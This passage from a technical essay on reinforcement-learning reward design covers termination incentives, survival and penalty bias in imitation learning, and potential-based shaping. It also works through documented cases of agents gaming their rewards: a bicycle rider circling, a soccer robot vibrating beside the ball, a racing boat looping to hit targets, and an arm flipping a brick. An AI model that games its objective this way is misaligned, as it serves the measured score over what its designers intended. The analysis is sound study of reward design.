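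Clipping negative rewards to zero can also favor erratic behavior over steady behavior. Suppose one robot alternates between steps worth +0.4 and −0.6, and another earns 0.1 on every step. Without clipping, the steady robot does better because the erratic one averages −0.1. Clipping raises the erratic robot's average to 0.2, above the steady robot's, because its −0.6 steps now count as zero.

### When falling pays

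Clipping is a response to a general problem. An agent that receives r on every step, for ever, has a return of

r + γr + γ²r + … = r/(1 − γ)

If ending the episode brings a one-off reward B and nothing afterwards, ending beats continuing whenever B is greater than r/(1 − γ). The break-even value of B depends heavily on the discount:

| Reward per step | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9988 |
|---|---|---|---|
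| −2 | −20 | −200 | −1,667 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 90 | 750 |

With γ = 0.99 and a penalty of 2 per step, staying alive indefinitely gives a return of −200. Falling immediately gives 0, or −50 if the designer adds a penalty of 50 for falls. Falling therefore gives the higher return unless its penalty exceeds 200. A robot that could learn to walk well would eventually avoid the per-step penalties, but early in training it has experienced only bad walking.

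Hwangbo and colleagues, who used γ = 0.9988 for walking, gave this as their reason for a bounded kernel. If the cost is simply the size of the tracking error, it is high at the start of training and falling becomes the more rewarding strategy. They replaced it with a logistic kernel, which up to sign is

1/(eˣ + 2 + e⁻ˣ)

where x is the scaled error. It has a flat top with a value of 0.25 and a tail that decays like exp(−x). They add that a Gaussian or another bell-shaped curve would serve the same purpose. This rests on their experience in training, since they report no comparison between the two.

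A bounded tracking term can still give the robot a reason to end the episode early. With the penalty 1 − exp(−e²/σ²), an untrained robot receives almost −1 per step, which makes staying alive worth almost −100. Adding 1 per step turns this into the reward exp(−e²/σ²), and staying alive is then never worth less than zero. If the robot can end the episode, that constant can determine whether it tries to stay up. A bounded tracking term also does not limit the other terms. Hwangbo and colleagues still had unbounded penalties on squared torque and joint speed, which they tuned against a fixed penalty of 1 for ending the episode.

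*Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) shows the failure on a simple pendulum. With negative rewards and a value of zero after failure, none of the tested algorithms learned the optimal policy, and the agent kept repeating the same failure.

When rewards are positive, the same mechanism discourages falls. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trains simulated characters to imitate recorded motion, ends the episode at a fall and gives zero reward for the remaining time. Ending the episode also keeps the training data from filling up with characters struggling on the ground. A fall loses more reward as the character improves. At γ = 0.99, a character that earns 0.9 per step loses 90 in discounted future reward by falling, while a beginner that earns 0.02 per step loses only 2.

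A time limit needs different treatment from a fall. Rudin and colleagues reset their robots after 20 seconds, but the policy and the critic don't receive the elapsed time as an input. If the learner treats the reset as a real ending, it assigns zero future reward to a robot in mid-stride whose expected future reward is 90. They therefore add the critic's estimate of future reward at a time-out, but not at a fall.

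Some methods end episodes only partially. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) describes one in which breaking a constraint, such as a joint limit, raises a termination probability δ, and the learner receives (1 − δ) · r. This shrinks penalties along with rewards. If a step brings 0.2 for the task and −1 for power use, the total is −0.8, but breaking a constraint with δ = 0.5 raises it to −0.4. The paper avoids this by making every term non-negative and bounded, which means rewarding low power use instead of penalizing high power use.

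### When finishing does not pay

Positive per-step rewards give the agent an incentive to prolong episodes that are supposed to end. Suppose a robot arm receives exp(−d²/σ²) per step at distance d from a goal, with σ = 0.5 metres, plus a bonus of 10 for touching the goal, which ends the episode. At 16 centimetres, the exponential term gives about 0.9 per step. With γ = 0.99, hovering there indefinitely yields a discounted return of about 90, compared with 10 for touching the goal. Touching the goal would yield the higher return only if γ were below about 0.91.

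A bonus above 100 would remove the incentive to hover, because the kernel's discounted return cannot exceed 100 at γ = 0.99. The designer could also let the episode continue after the robot reaches the goal. Subtracting a constant from the reward at every step discourages hovering, but it can bring back the incentive to fail early. Potential-based shaping is another option if the potential is zero wherever an episode ends.

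*Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) gives a walking robot its task reward only in the last part of a fixed-length episode, so the robot earns nothing for loitering near the target early on. But the penalties apply throughout the episode and are larger while the robot walks, and the paper notes that this combination had an unintended effect on the optimal behaviour. Discounting gives the robot one reason to delay walking. At γ = 0.99, the penalties for a walk that starts 200 steps later count only 13 per cent as much.

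### Survival and penalty bias in imitation learning

The sign of the reward also matters when the reward is learned rather than written by hand. In adversarial imitation learning, a discriminator network learns to tell an expert's behaviour from the agent's. Its output D is the estimated probability that an action came from the expert, and the agent's reward is some function of D. If that function is always positive, the agent may prolong the episode instead of finishing the task (survival bias). If it is always negative, the agent may end the episode as soon as possible (penalty bias).

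Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, compared eight such functions on six simulated control tasks. These are the returns for five of them with PPO and five expert demonstrations, on a scale where 1 is roughly expert performance:

| Reward | Ant | BipedalWalker | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D (0 to 1) | 1.11 | 0.90 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
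| −log(1 − D) (positive) | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| exp(D) (1 to 2.7) | −0.01 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| log D (negative) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| log D − log(1 − D) (either sign) | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.11 | 0.91 |

The negative reward worked on HalfCheetah and Reacher but failed on the other four tasks. Penalty bias predicts this split because, in the standard versions of these tasks, HalfCheetah and Reacher run for a fixed time, while a fall or a bad posture ends the episode in the other four.

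Wang concludes that survival bias may be less widespread than researchers had assumed, since the positive logarithmic reward, −log(1 − D), did well on all six tasks. But most of these tasks reward an agent for keeping going, so survival bias is unlikely to do much harm in them. The poor results of exp(D) are weak evidence that survival bias can still occur. This reward is at least 1 per step even when the agent behaves nothing like the expert, and Wang suspects that this damages early learning.

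The failures in the last row are surprising because other researchers had proposed that function as an unbiased reward. One likely reason for them is that the function is negative whenever D is below one half. Early in training, the discriminator can easily recognise the agent, so the function acts as a penalty on most steps. The results also depend on the algorithm. On BipedalWalker, the same function did very well when Wang replaced PPO with TD3, which learns from stored experience, whereas log D failed with all four algorithms in the study.

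## Adding guidance without changing the best policy

Most of the bad incentives in the previous section arise because the agent keeps earning reward for as long as it stays in a certain state, such as close to a goal or upright. A designer can instead reward the change from one state to the next. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that one form of such a reward guides the agent without changing which policies are best.

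### The theorem and its proof

The designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, which gives every state a number, ideally higher in states that are closer to success. On every move from s to s′ the agent receives its usual reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

with the same discount γ that the learner uses. Suppose that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, that γ is below 1, that Φ is bounded and stays fixed during training, and that the task goes on for ever. Then a policy is optimal under R + F exactly when it is optimal under R.

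For the proof, write out the discounted shaping rewards of the first three steps:

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)

γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The first term of each line cancels the second term of the next. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains, and γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows. Shaping therefore adds −Φ(s₀) to the return. The agent can't influence its starting state, so this amount is the same for every policy.

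Starting the sum in any state s with any first action a gives

Q_shaped(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

In his lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) notes that this holds for every policy, not only the optimal one. A policy that is nearly optimal under the shaped reward is therefore nearly optimal under the original. Advantages don't change, because V and Q shift by the same Φ(s).

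### Why circling doesn't pay

Suppose a robot can walk from A to B, and from B either back to A or on to a goal that pays 1 and ends the episode. A designer adds a bonus of 0.1 for every move from A to B. With γ = 0.99, walking straight to the goal returns 0.1 + 0.99 = 1.09, while circling between A and B for ever returns 0.1/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 5.03. (An early agent that was learning to ride a bicycle went round in circles for the same reason.)

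If the bonus now comes from a potential that is 0 at A, 0.1 at B and 0 at the goal, moving to B earns 0.099. Moving back loses 0.1 one step later, which discounting reduces to 0.099, so going to B and back earns nothing. Walking to the goal returns 0.99, the same as without shaping.

Some circuits earn shaping reward. With Φ(A) = −1 and Φ(B) = −0.5, one circuit earns 0.0199, and circling forever earns 1 in total. But the return for walking to the goal also rises by 1, from 0.99 to 1.99. Bahrpeyma notes that a loop may collect shaping reward, but no policy can raise its shaped return by looping.

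### What "necessary" means

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If F does not have the potential-based form, then training on R + F can produce a suboptimal policy in at least one environment, though not necessarily in all of them. The only other change that is safe in every environment is multiplying all rewards by a positive constant or adding a constant to them.

Some other shaping terms are also harmless in particular tasks. The 0.1 bonus above, for example, would be harmless if the robot could not return from B to A. A designer who knows something about the task can therefore use a wider range of terms. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

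### An exponential potential and a linear one

If a task's only reward is 1 for reaching a goal d steps away, the optimal value is γ^(d−1), because the reward arrives on the last step. This value is proportional to γ^d, which decays exponentially with distance. At γ = 0.99, γ^d equals exp(−d/99.5), the unsquared kernel with a width of about 100 steps.

The table compares the shaping reward for one step under Φ = γ^d and under the simpler Φ = −d, with γ = 0.99:

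| Move | Φ = γ^d, d = 100 | Φ = −d, d = 100 | Φ = −d, d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step closer | 0 | 1.99 | 1.09 |
| Idle | −0.0037 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| One step away | −0.0073 | 0.01 | −0.89 |

The exponential potential gives a shaping reward of exactly 0 for a step toward the goal and a negative reward for any other step. With the linear potential, an agent that idles 100 steps from the goal receives 1.00 on every step, and it still receives a small positive reward if it walks away.

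The optimal policy is the same in both cases. Under the linear potential, an agent that idles forever collects 1.00/(1 − 0.99) = 100. One that walks to the goal collects the same 100 in shaping, plus 0.37 for the goal, but the learner has to detect this small difference between totals of about 100.

Suppose a greedy Q-learner has a learning rate of 0.1 and starts with all estimates at zero. If it tries idling first, the estimate for idling rises above those for the untried actions, so it idles again. After 100 such steps, the estimate is about 9.5. A first step towards the goal then gets an estimate of only 0.2, so the learner goes back to idling. Under the exponential potential, the estimate for idling immediately falls below those for the untried actions, and the learner tries something else.

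The best potential depends on the base reward, so it is not always exponential. If each step gives a reward of −1 and nothing is discounted, the optimal value is −d. With this linear function as the potential, the total reward is 0 for a step towards the goal and −1 for staying in place. Klassen describes a similar grid experiment by Ng and colleagues. Moves go in the intended direction at least 80 per cent of the time, and the potential is minus the distance divided by 0.8. In both tasks, the potential that works well approximates the optimal value.

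### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains why early learning depends so much on Φ. Compare a Q-learner that receives shaping with another that doesn't, but whose initial estimates are higher by Φ(s). On the same experience, the first corrects its estimate in proportion to

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

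The second learner has Q + Φ wherever the first has Q, so both make the same correction, and their tables always differ by Φ(s). If the learners choose actions from the differences between estimates, as greedy and ε-greedy learners do, they also behave identically.

With Φ = −d, shaping is thus equivalent to starting with an estimate of −100 for a state whose true value is 0.37. Wiewiora warns that starting estimates below the true values can make the time to find a goal grow exponentially with the size of the problem. In deterministic environments, optimistic starting estimates keep that time polynomial.

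Müller and Kudenko turn this into a design rule in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The first update raises an action's estimate only if its shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ) times the starting estimate, so the shaped reward should be above that threshold for progress and below it for idling. Adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential adds b to every shaping reward, except when the episode ends. The designer can therefore choose b so that the threshold separates progress from idling, without changing the network's initial outputs.

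For Φ = −d, γ = 0.99 and estimates that start at zero, b = −1 makes the potential 100 − d. At 50 steps from the goal, the shaping reward is 0.49 for progress and −0.5 for idling. But the potential at the goal has to stay at zero, so the total reward for the last step is the goal reward of 1 minus the previous potential of 99, or −98. A learner that reaches the goal for the first time will then avoid it. Müller and Kudenko therefore also limit the potential's scale. For this task, Φ should lie between 0 and the goal reward. Dividing the potential by 100 gives 1 − d/100. The shaping reward is then still positive for progress and negative for idling, and the total reward for the last step is +0.01.

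Their grid experiments show how sensitive a simple learner can be. With the optimal value itself as the potential, Q-learners whose estimates started at −1 or 1 did not converge within 100,000 steps. Those that started at 0 learned quickly but took much longer to settle, because untried actions tied with correct ones. A start just below zero solved this. (The paper prints it as 0.01 but describes it as pessimistic, so a minus sign is probably missing.)

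The effect was less clear with neural networks. On Mountain Car, where a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill and each step gives a reward of -1, the agent solved the task reliably only with shifts of 0 and 1, and did best with 1, the value from the formula. On Cart Pole, where each step gives a reward of 1, every shift of zero or below helped, and positive shifts ruined learning.

### Small improvements can earn a penalty

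Discounting can outweigh an improvement when a robot's error changes by tiny amounts, unlike distance on a grid, which changes by a whole step with each move. With a positive potential, the shaping reward is positive only if Φ rises by more than Φ(s)·(1 − γ)/γ.

With the Gaussian kernel as the potential, σ = 0.5 m/s and γ = 0.99, a robot with an error of 0.1 m/s has to reduce it by 0.013 m/s in one control step to earn a positive shaping reward. A robot that tracks its command perfectly receives −0.01 on every step. Better actions still earn more than worse ones, so the theorem holds, but a learner with poor value estimates can easily treat these negative rewards as evidence that good actions are bad.

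Müller and Kudenko recommend potentials that grow exponentially. For exp(−d/σ), the shaping reward for one step of progress is

(γ · exp(1/σ) − 1) · Φ(s)

Its sign depends only on the width σ and the discount γ, not on the distance. Progress earns a positive reward when σ is below 1/ln(1/γ), which is 99.5 steps at γ = 0.99. At a distance of 100, a width of 20 steps gives +0.0003 for progress, while a width of 500 gives −0.0066. In their grid experiments, which use γ = 0.95, they raise 32 to the power of a distance score between 0 and 1. On a 25-by-25 grid, this corresponds to a width of 14 steps, below the limit of 19.5.

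A narrow exponential still has a flat tail, though, and using it as a potential doesn't change that.

### When the episode ends

The proof assumes an endless task. If an episode stops after N steps, shaping adds γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) to the return, and the agent's actions influence the final state s_N.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a counterexample with two final states. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. From a state with potential 0, the shaped rewards are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ. The final state with no reward therefore has the higher shaped reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

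The remedy is to set the potential Φ to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit. Φ keeps its ordinary value when another episode passes through the same state. Grześ earlier suggested dropping the shaping reward for the last move, but that fails because the states just before the end can also have unequal potentials.

The correct rule can produce rewards that look wrong in a log. With Φ = −d, a robot that falls over 100 steps from the goal receives +100 on its last step. If it also started there, the discounted total is 100, the same as if it had idled or walked, so the fall brings no net gain. A learner may still pursue the large final reward until its value estimates reflect this. In the grid version where each step gave a reward of −1, the agent in some of Müller and Kudenko's runs kept returning to a state where the time limit had cut off an earlier episode.

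Time limits need an exception if the learner adds the critic's estimate of future reward at a time-out, as Rudin and colleagues do when training walking robots. Such a learner treats the task as continuing past the time-out. Its critic estimates V − Φ, so the two Φ terms cancel only if the potential keeps its ordinary value at the time-out.

### Potentials that change during training

A kernel whose width shrinks during training is a potential that changes with time. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee survives if each move uses the potential in force at departure and the one in force at arrival:

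F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

The same terms then cancel. Suppose σ drops from 1 to 0.5 m/s while a robot's error is 0.5 m/s. The Gaussian potential falls from 0.78 to 0.37, so the robot receives a penalty of −0.41 even though its error did not change. Using the new width for both states removes this penalty but breaks the cancellation.

Bahrpeyma's review of the theory of such changing rewards adds two warnings. The first applies to learners that reuse stored experience. The proof that shaping preserves the best policy no longer holds if the shaping term combines an old potential for the state the learner left with a newer one for the state it entered. Recomputing both with the current potential gives ordinary fixed shaping at that moment, but the learner then faces a new problem after every update. The second warning applies to potentials that depend on the learner itself, such as a kernel whose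 width follows the robot's running error. Invariance is then guaranteed only for an enlarged process whose state includes the learner, not for the original task.

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, learn the potential while the agent trains. A small model that reads images and text compares pairs of camera pictures and picks the one that looks closer to the goal. A network turns these choices into a score between 0 and 0.9, just below the goal reward of 1, and the system recomputes the stored shaping rewards after each update. The choices were only 48 to 75 per cent accurate across seven robot-arm tasks. Such scores still improved on the sparse reward in all five main tasks when used as potentials, but they interfered with learning in three of the five when added directly to the reward.

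They also replaced the model with an artificial labeller that was always wrong. Over 20 runs of a door-opening task, the agent progressed more slowly at first but still learned to earn the sparse reward.

### Advice that is not a potential

People often give advice about actions ("push in the direction the pole is leaning"), which is hard to express as a potential over states. Dynamic potential-based advice, a method from 2015, was meant to learn a suitable potential Φ(s, a) during training. It was claimed to leave the optimal policy unchanged if Φ starts at zero.

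*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) identified the mistake. Shaping lowers each action value by the current Φₜ(s, a), which differs between actions, rather than by its starting value of zero. More simply, the claim can't be right because the method trains Φ until γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals the advice on average, so the agent eventually receives the advice itself as a reward.

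They tested this on a grid of four squares with advice that rewarded moves away from the goal. The agent never settled on the optimal policy, even with more exploration. Adding Φₜ(s, a) back when choosing actions let the agent learn the optimal policy, but good advice then slowed learning. The latest Φ is more negative than the earlier values that shaped the reward, so the correction discourages the actions that the advice supports.

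Their replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), does not change the reward. The agent learns Q from the base reward and Φ from the advice, and picks the action with the highest Q − ξΦ. Φ accumulates the advice with a minus sign, so subtracting it favours advised actions. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls to 0 over a set number of episodes, after which the advice has no influence. PIES learned faster with good advice and recovered from bad advice. However, Behboudian and colleagues tuned the fading time separately for each case, choosing 5 episodes for the bad advice on the small grid and 50 for the good. The guarantee is useful mainly to designers who don't know whether their advice is good, and they couldn't match the fading time to the advice in this way.

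Fading also fails when the agent needs the extra reward throughout. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where agents seldom score without a bonus for exploring unfamiliar screens. They adapted PIES to fade out this bonus by the middle of training. The score rose at first, then fell as the bonus disappeared, and never recovered.

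An older method that makes the bonus potential-based never scored. It adds the bonus during the episode and subtracts all of it at the end, dividing by γ^(N−1) to offset discounting, where N is the number of steps. With γ = 0.99 and an episode of 1,000 steps, a bonus of 1 at the start becomes a final penalty of about 23,000.

ADOPS keeps the bonus but corrects it when it would change which actions the agent prefers. One critic estimates the value of the task reward and another the value of the bonus. Suppose an action is worth 2 less than average for the task, and the expected discounted future bonus falls from 10 to 9. An immediate bonus of 3 would make the action look as good as average, so ADOPS cuts any larger bonus to just below 3. For actions that are at least average for the task, it raises the bonus where necessary.

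This is more general than potential-based shaping because the total bonus can depend on the agent's actions. The proof assumes that the critics are accurate and that the learner settles only on policies that no single change of action would clearly improve. Critics are very inaccurate early in training, so one variant phases in the correction gradually. Over 20 runs, it was the only version that Forbes and colleagues report as significantly better than the plain exploration bonus (p = 0.038), although every version beat PIES.

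### A running humanoid: easier tuning, little extra speed

In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues compared both kinds of shaping on a simulated MIT Humanoid that learned to run with PPO. The base reward already contained exponential kernels for speed and turning rate, along with penalties. They added three exponential terms, for upright posture, body height and leg alignment, either directly or as potentials.

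Over ten runs each, the potential-based version learned slightly faster and reached a slightly higher base reward. Its runs also differed less from one another, with a final variance of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for direct shaping and 2.03 for the base reward alone. Its larger benefit was that the results hardly changed when the weight of each term was varied from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. With direct shaping, large weights made the robot neglect the base reward, especially when the weight was on upright posture, because a running body naturally sways.

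The small gain in speed fits the theory. Jeon and colleagues point out that potential-based shaping leaves the advantages and the policy gradient unchanged. It can therefore help PPO only while the critic is inaccurate. The base reward here also already gave plenty of guidance.

There is one complication. They set γ = 1 in the shaping formula but kept 0.99 in the learner, because training was unstable otherwise, and they acknowledge that this gives up exact invariance. The loss is easy to calculate:

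Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The bracketed term is proper potential-based shaping, and the remainder is direct shaping at one per cent of the weight. Even when the shaping weight is ten times its tuned value, the direct part has only a tenth of the tuned weight. This probably explains why the method remained robust, and it suggests that γ = 1 is a reasonable compromise for kernels whose values stay near their maximum. With 0.99 in the formula, a robot with perfect posture would have received a small penalty on every step.

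### Pushing a box: a case where potentials did badly

The comparison had the opposite result on a sparse-reward task. In *Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks*, Schubert, Oguz and Toussaint (2021) trained a simulated robot to push a box to a target on a table 3 units wide. The base reward was 1 while the box was within 0.1 units of the target and 0 otherwise. The guidance came from a rough plan that the robot could not follow exactly.

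They first compared two potentials. One was minus the distance from the box to the target. The other was a Gaussian kernel on the distance to the nearest point of the plan, multiplied by how far along the plan that point lay. The distance potential worked best when the robot only had to push straight ahead. When the robot first had to move around the box, the distance potential failed, and Gaussians with σ = 0.1 or 0.2 did best. These results are weak evidence about kernel shapes, because only the Gaussian potential included the planned route.

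They then used the same Gaussian as a direct reward, capped at 0.5 outside the target area. This method, which they call final-volume-preserving shaping, no longer guarantees that the optimal policy stays the same, only that an optimal agent ends up in the right region. That guarantee requires reaching the target to be worth more than waiting outside for 0.5 per step. If the target is t steps away and the agent gets no reward on the way, this means γ^(t−1) > 0.5, so a target 60 steps away needs γ above 0.988. If every step along the route can increase the reward, this condition no longer applies, which is how a discount factor of 0.9 could work here.

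In the main task, with 40 agents per method, some agents trained with the direct reward succeeded consistently after about 300 practice episodes, while none trained with potential-based shaping did after 1,500. Schubert and colleagues explain that potential-based shaping adds reward when the agent reaches a useful position and subtracts it when the agent leaves. An agent that passes through a useful position therefore learns little from having been there.

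The scale of the potential may have contributed to the method's failure. Schubert and colleagues multiplied the Gaussian by 50, which gives a potential of up to 25. With γ = 0.9, an agent resting exactly at the end of the plan receives −2.5 from shaping and 1 from the task at each step, for a total of −1.5. Far from the plan, the total is about 0. The optimal policy is still to stay at the target, but a critic whose values start near zero will at first rate success as worse than failure. Applying Müller and Kudenko's later rule about scale and starting values would have revealed this problem. However, Schubert and colleagues found 50 to be a robust choice in their tests, so a smaller factor might not have made the method work.

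### The guarantee covers the base reward only

The theorem's guarantees are all relative to the reward R. If the best policy under R is not what the designer wants, no choice of potential can correct it.

Bora's humanoid crept forward when told to stand still. A penalty of 1.5 times the speed on zero commands fixed this by changing the optimal policy. Using the penalty as a potential instead, Φ = −1.5|v|, would preserve the original optimum and so would not fix the creeping. A robot creeping at a steady 0.1 m/s would receive +0.0015 per step, which adds up to 0.15 after discounting and cancels its starting potential, leaving creeping as attractive as before.

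Jeon and colleagues recommend the potential-based form whenever a reward depends only on the state. That is good advice for terms that only guide learning, but the form can remove the effect of a term that specifies behaviour the designer wants. Their height term, for example, had a target of 0.60 metres. The robot ran at an average height of 0.596 metres with direct shaping and 0.639 metres with the potential-based form. The extra 4 centimetres don't matter if the target was only meant to help the robot learn to stay up. If the robot has to pass under something, the height term belongs in the base reward.

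## Documented cases of agents misled by shaped rewards

The best-known failure of reward shaping was published a year before the theorem. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated rider to keep a bicycle upright and steer it to a point 1,000 metres away. In their first experiments, they rewarded the rider for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The rider went round the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen quotes their explanation that the reward function did reward circling.

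Suppose each metre of progress towards the goal earns 1 and moving away isn't penalised. On a circle with a radius of 35 metres, the rider gets 70 metres closer to a distant goal during half of each lap, then moves 70 metres away. Each lap therefore earns 70, and fifteen laps earn more than the 1,000 available for riding straight to the goal. The straight line earns about three times as much reward per metre, so a learner that discounts heavily would still prefer the straight line if it could steer well enough. A rider that can barely balance may be unable to ride straight to the goal, but it already earns some reward by circling.

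The direct fix is to make the penalty for moving a metre away from the goal equal to the reward for moving a metre closer. A complete lap then yields no net shaping reward, as it would under potential-based shaping. Randløv and Alstrøm later solved the combined problem of balancing and riding to the goal.

Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give a different account, in which the designer adds a reward for balancing and the accumulated balancing reward outweighs the reward for reaching the goal. This could happen, but it would be a different fault with a different remedy. Penalizing movement away from the goal would not fix it, because the rider would still collect the balancing reward wherever it went, as long as it stayed upright.

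### Touching the ball and hitting the targets

Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures to shaping rewards that were not potential-based. In one case they reported, a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stay beside it and vibrate. If a touch earns 0.01 and a goal earns 1, a robot that taps the ball ten times a second can, without having to beat any opponents, earn as much as a goal every ten seconds.

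Andre and Teller (1999), in *Evolving Team Darwin United*, show one way to keep such a reward from outweighing the main objective. They bred a simulated soccer team by genetic programming, which repeatedly selects and recombines the best-scoring programs. Their scoring list ran from getting near the ball, through kicking it, to scoring goals and winning, and each item counted for more than all the earlier ones combined. The kicking score could vary only between 0 and 1 over a match, and they then divided it by 100, while goals counted in whole points, so no amount of kicking could make up for a goal.

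The small reward items decided which programs survived while no team could score, but they hardly mattered once teams scored regularly. The team that played at RoboCup-98 won one match, drew one and lost one, and 17 teams placed above it.

The same list would probably work less well with PPO. Genetic programming compares total scores, so a difference of 0.01 can decide between two otherwise equal programs. In PPO, that difference can be hard to distinguish from noise, because the advantage estimate also contains the noise of every larger term. Limiting how often an event can earn its reward suits PPO better, and Jenelten and colleagues used such a limit to stop their robots from dragging their feet towards a foothold.

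OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the score of the boat-racing video game *CoastRunners*. This case is often grouped with the previous two, but its reward had no shaping term. Most human players take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, but the score comes from hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a wide circle and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and drove the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

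In this case, the agent's only reward was for hitting green blocks, and circling earned more of it than racing did. DeepMind (2020) describes that reward as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy, which implies that the agent also had an original reward for finishing. It had none. A potential-based term would have preserved the optimal policy under a finishing reward, but added to the reward the agent actually had, it would have kept circling better than racing.

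OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations, having people evaluate the agent's episodes, and using experience with similar games to infer the goal. It did not report trying any of these methods on the boat. A designer with access to the boat's position could also reward progress along the course and penalize going backwards.

### The brick that counted as lifted

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. An episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. The full reward increased with each stage of the task:

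| Stage | Reward |
|---|---|
| Gripper approaches the brick | 0 to 0.125 |
| Gripper is at the brick | 0.125 |
| Brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Held brick approaches the second brick | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Bricks are stacked | 1 |

While Popov and colleagues were designing these reward components, the arm learned to flip the brick over instead of picking it up. They explain only that the grasping reward used the wrong reference point on the brick. Presumably the point was on a part of the brick that rises when the brick turns over, so the height test passed without a grasp. The case is usually called block stacking, although the fault was in the grasping reward.

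Popov and colleagues don't state a fix, but their diagnosis implies that the height should be measured at a point that turning the brick cannot raise. A different reward curve would not have helped, because any reward that increases with the measured height would still increase when the brick was turned. They describe the smooth terms only as non-linear and bounded, which fits an exponential but also many other curves.

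Two more failures came from the order of the stages. In one, the rewards for reaching and grasping led to a grip unsuitable for stacking. In the other, the arm held on to the brick and never stacked it, because letting go would end the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

In that second failure, suppose 10 steps pass between letting go and the moment the bricks count as stacked. At 0.25 per step, the arm loses 2.5 in reward. It then earns 1 per step instead of 0.25, so it makes up the loss in four steps. Stacking is clearly the better policy when more than about 14 steps remain, but an arm that has never stacked a brick has only experienced the loss.

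Only the full reward led to stacking when both bricks started on the table. The arm learned nothing useful from the stacking reward alone, and it got no further than grasping when the reward also covered reaching and grasping in steps. Popov and colleagues then greatly reduced the reward design needed by starting each episode at a random point along the path of a controller that could already do the task, and rewarding only success. Every training run then produced a reliable policy within a million steps, equivalent to less than an hour on 16 robots. This method requires an existing controller or a demonstrator.

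### Getting closer in the wrong place

An arm that never releases its brick is stuck at a local optimum, where every small change lowers the reward although a large change would raise it. Rewards for being close to a goal often create local optima. Trott, Zheng and colleagues studied them in *Keeping Your Distance* (2019), using a reward that depends only on where an episode ends. The reward is 1 if the episode ends within a small radius of the goal and −d otherwise, where d is the distance to the goal.

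In the point maze, the agent saw only its own coordinates and those of the goal. In all five runs with PPO and this reward, it learned to take a corridor at the top of the maze that leads near the goal but not to it, and it never reached the goal. A simulated four-legged "ant" in a U-shaped maze failed in the same way, because a wall separated it from a goal that was close in a straight line.

Unlike the boat, the trapped agent scores badly even by the specified reward, which is still highest for reaching the goal. This makes it a failure of learning rather than reward hacking.

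The reward was linear in distance, not exponential. Replacing −d with exp(−d/σ) would leave the trap in place, since both functions give a higher reward for ending 2 metres from the goal than for ending 3 metres away. A very narrow kernel would flatten the trap, but it would also remove the guidance. The potential-based form does not get the learner over the wall either, as the failed distance potential in Schubert and colleagues' box-pushing task showed.

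An agent can get stuck even when it never has to move away from its goal. In another task, the agent moves over a 13-by-13 grid of pixels, which all start switched off, and has to reproduce a target picture. The distance to the goal is the number of wrong pixels. If 20 pixels should be on, a random toggle on the blank grid makes the picture worse 88 per cent of the time. The agent therefore learns to stop toggling before it learns which pixels to toggle. In a Minecraft building task with a similar distance, agents stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes.

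Trott and colleagues' remedy, called Sibling Rivalry, runs two episodes from the same start with the same goal. Each episode treats the place where the other one ended as a place to avoid. An episode that misses the goal receives

min(0, −d(s, goal) + d(s, sibling's end))

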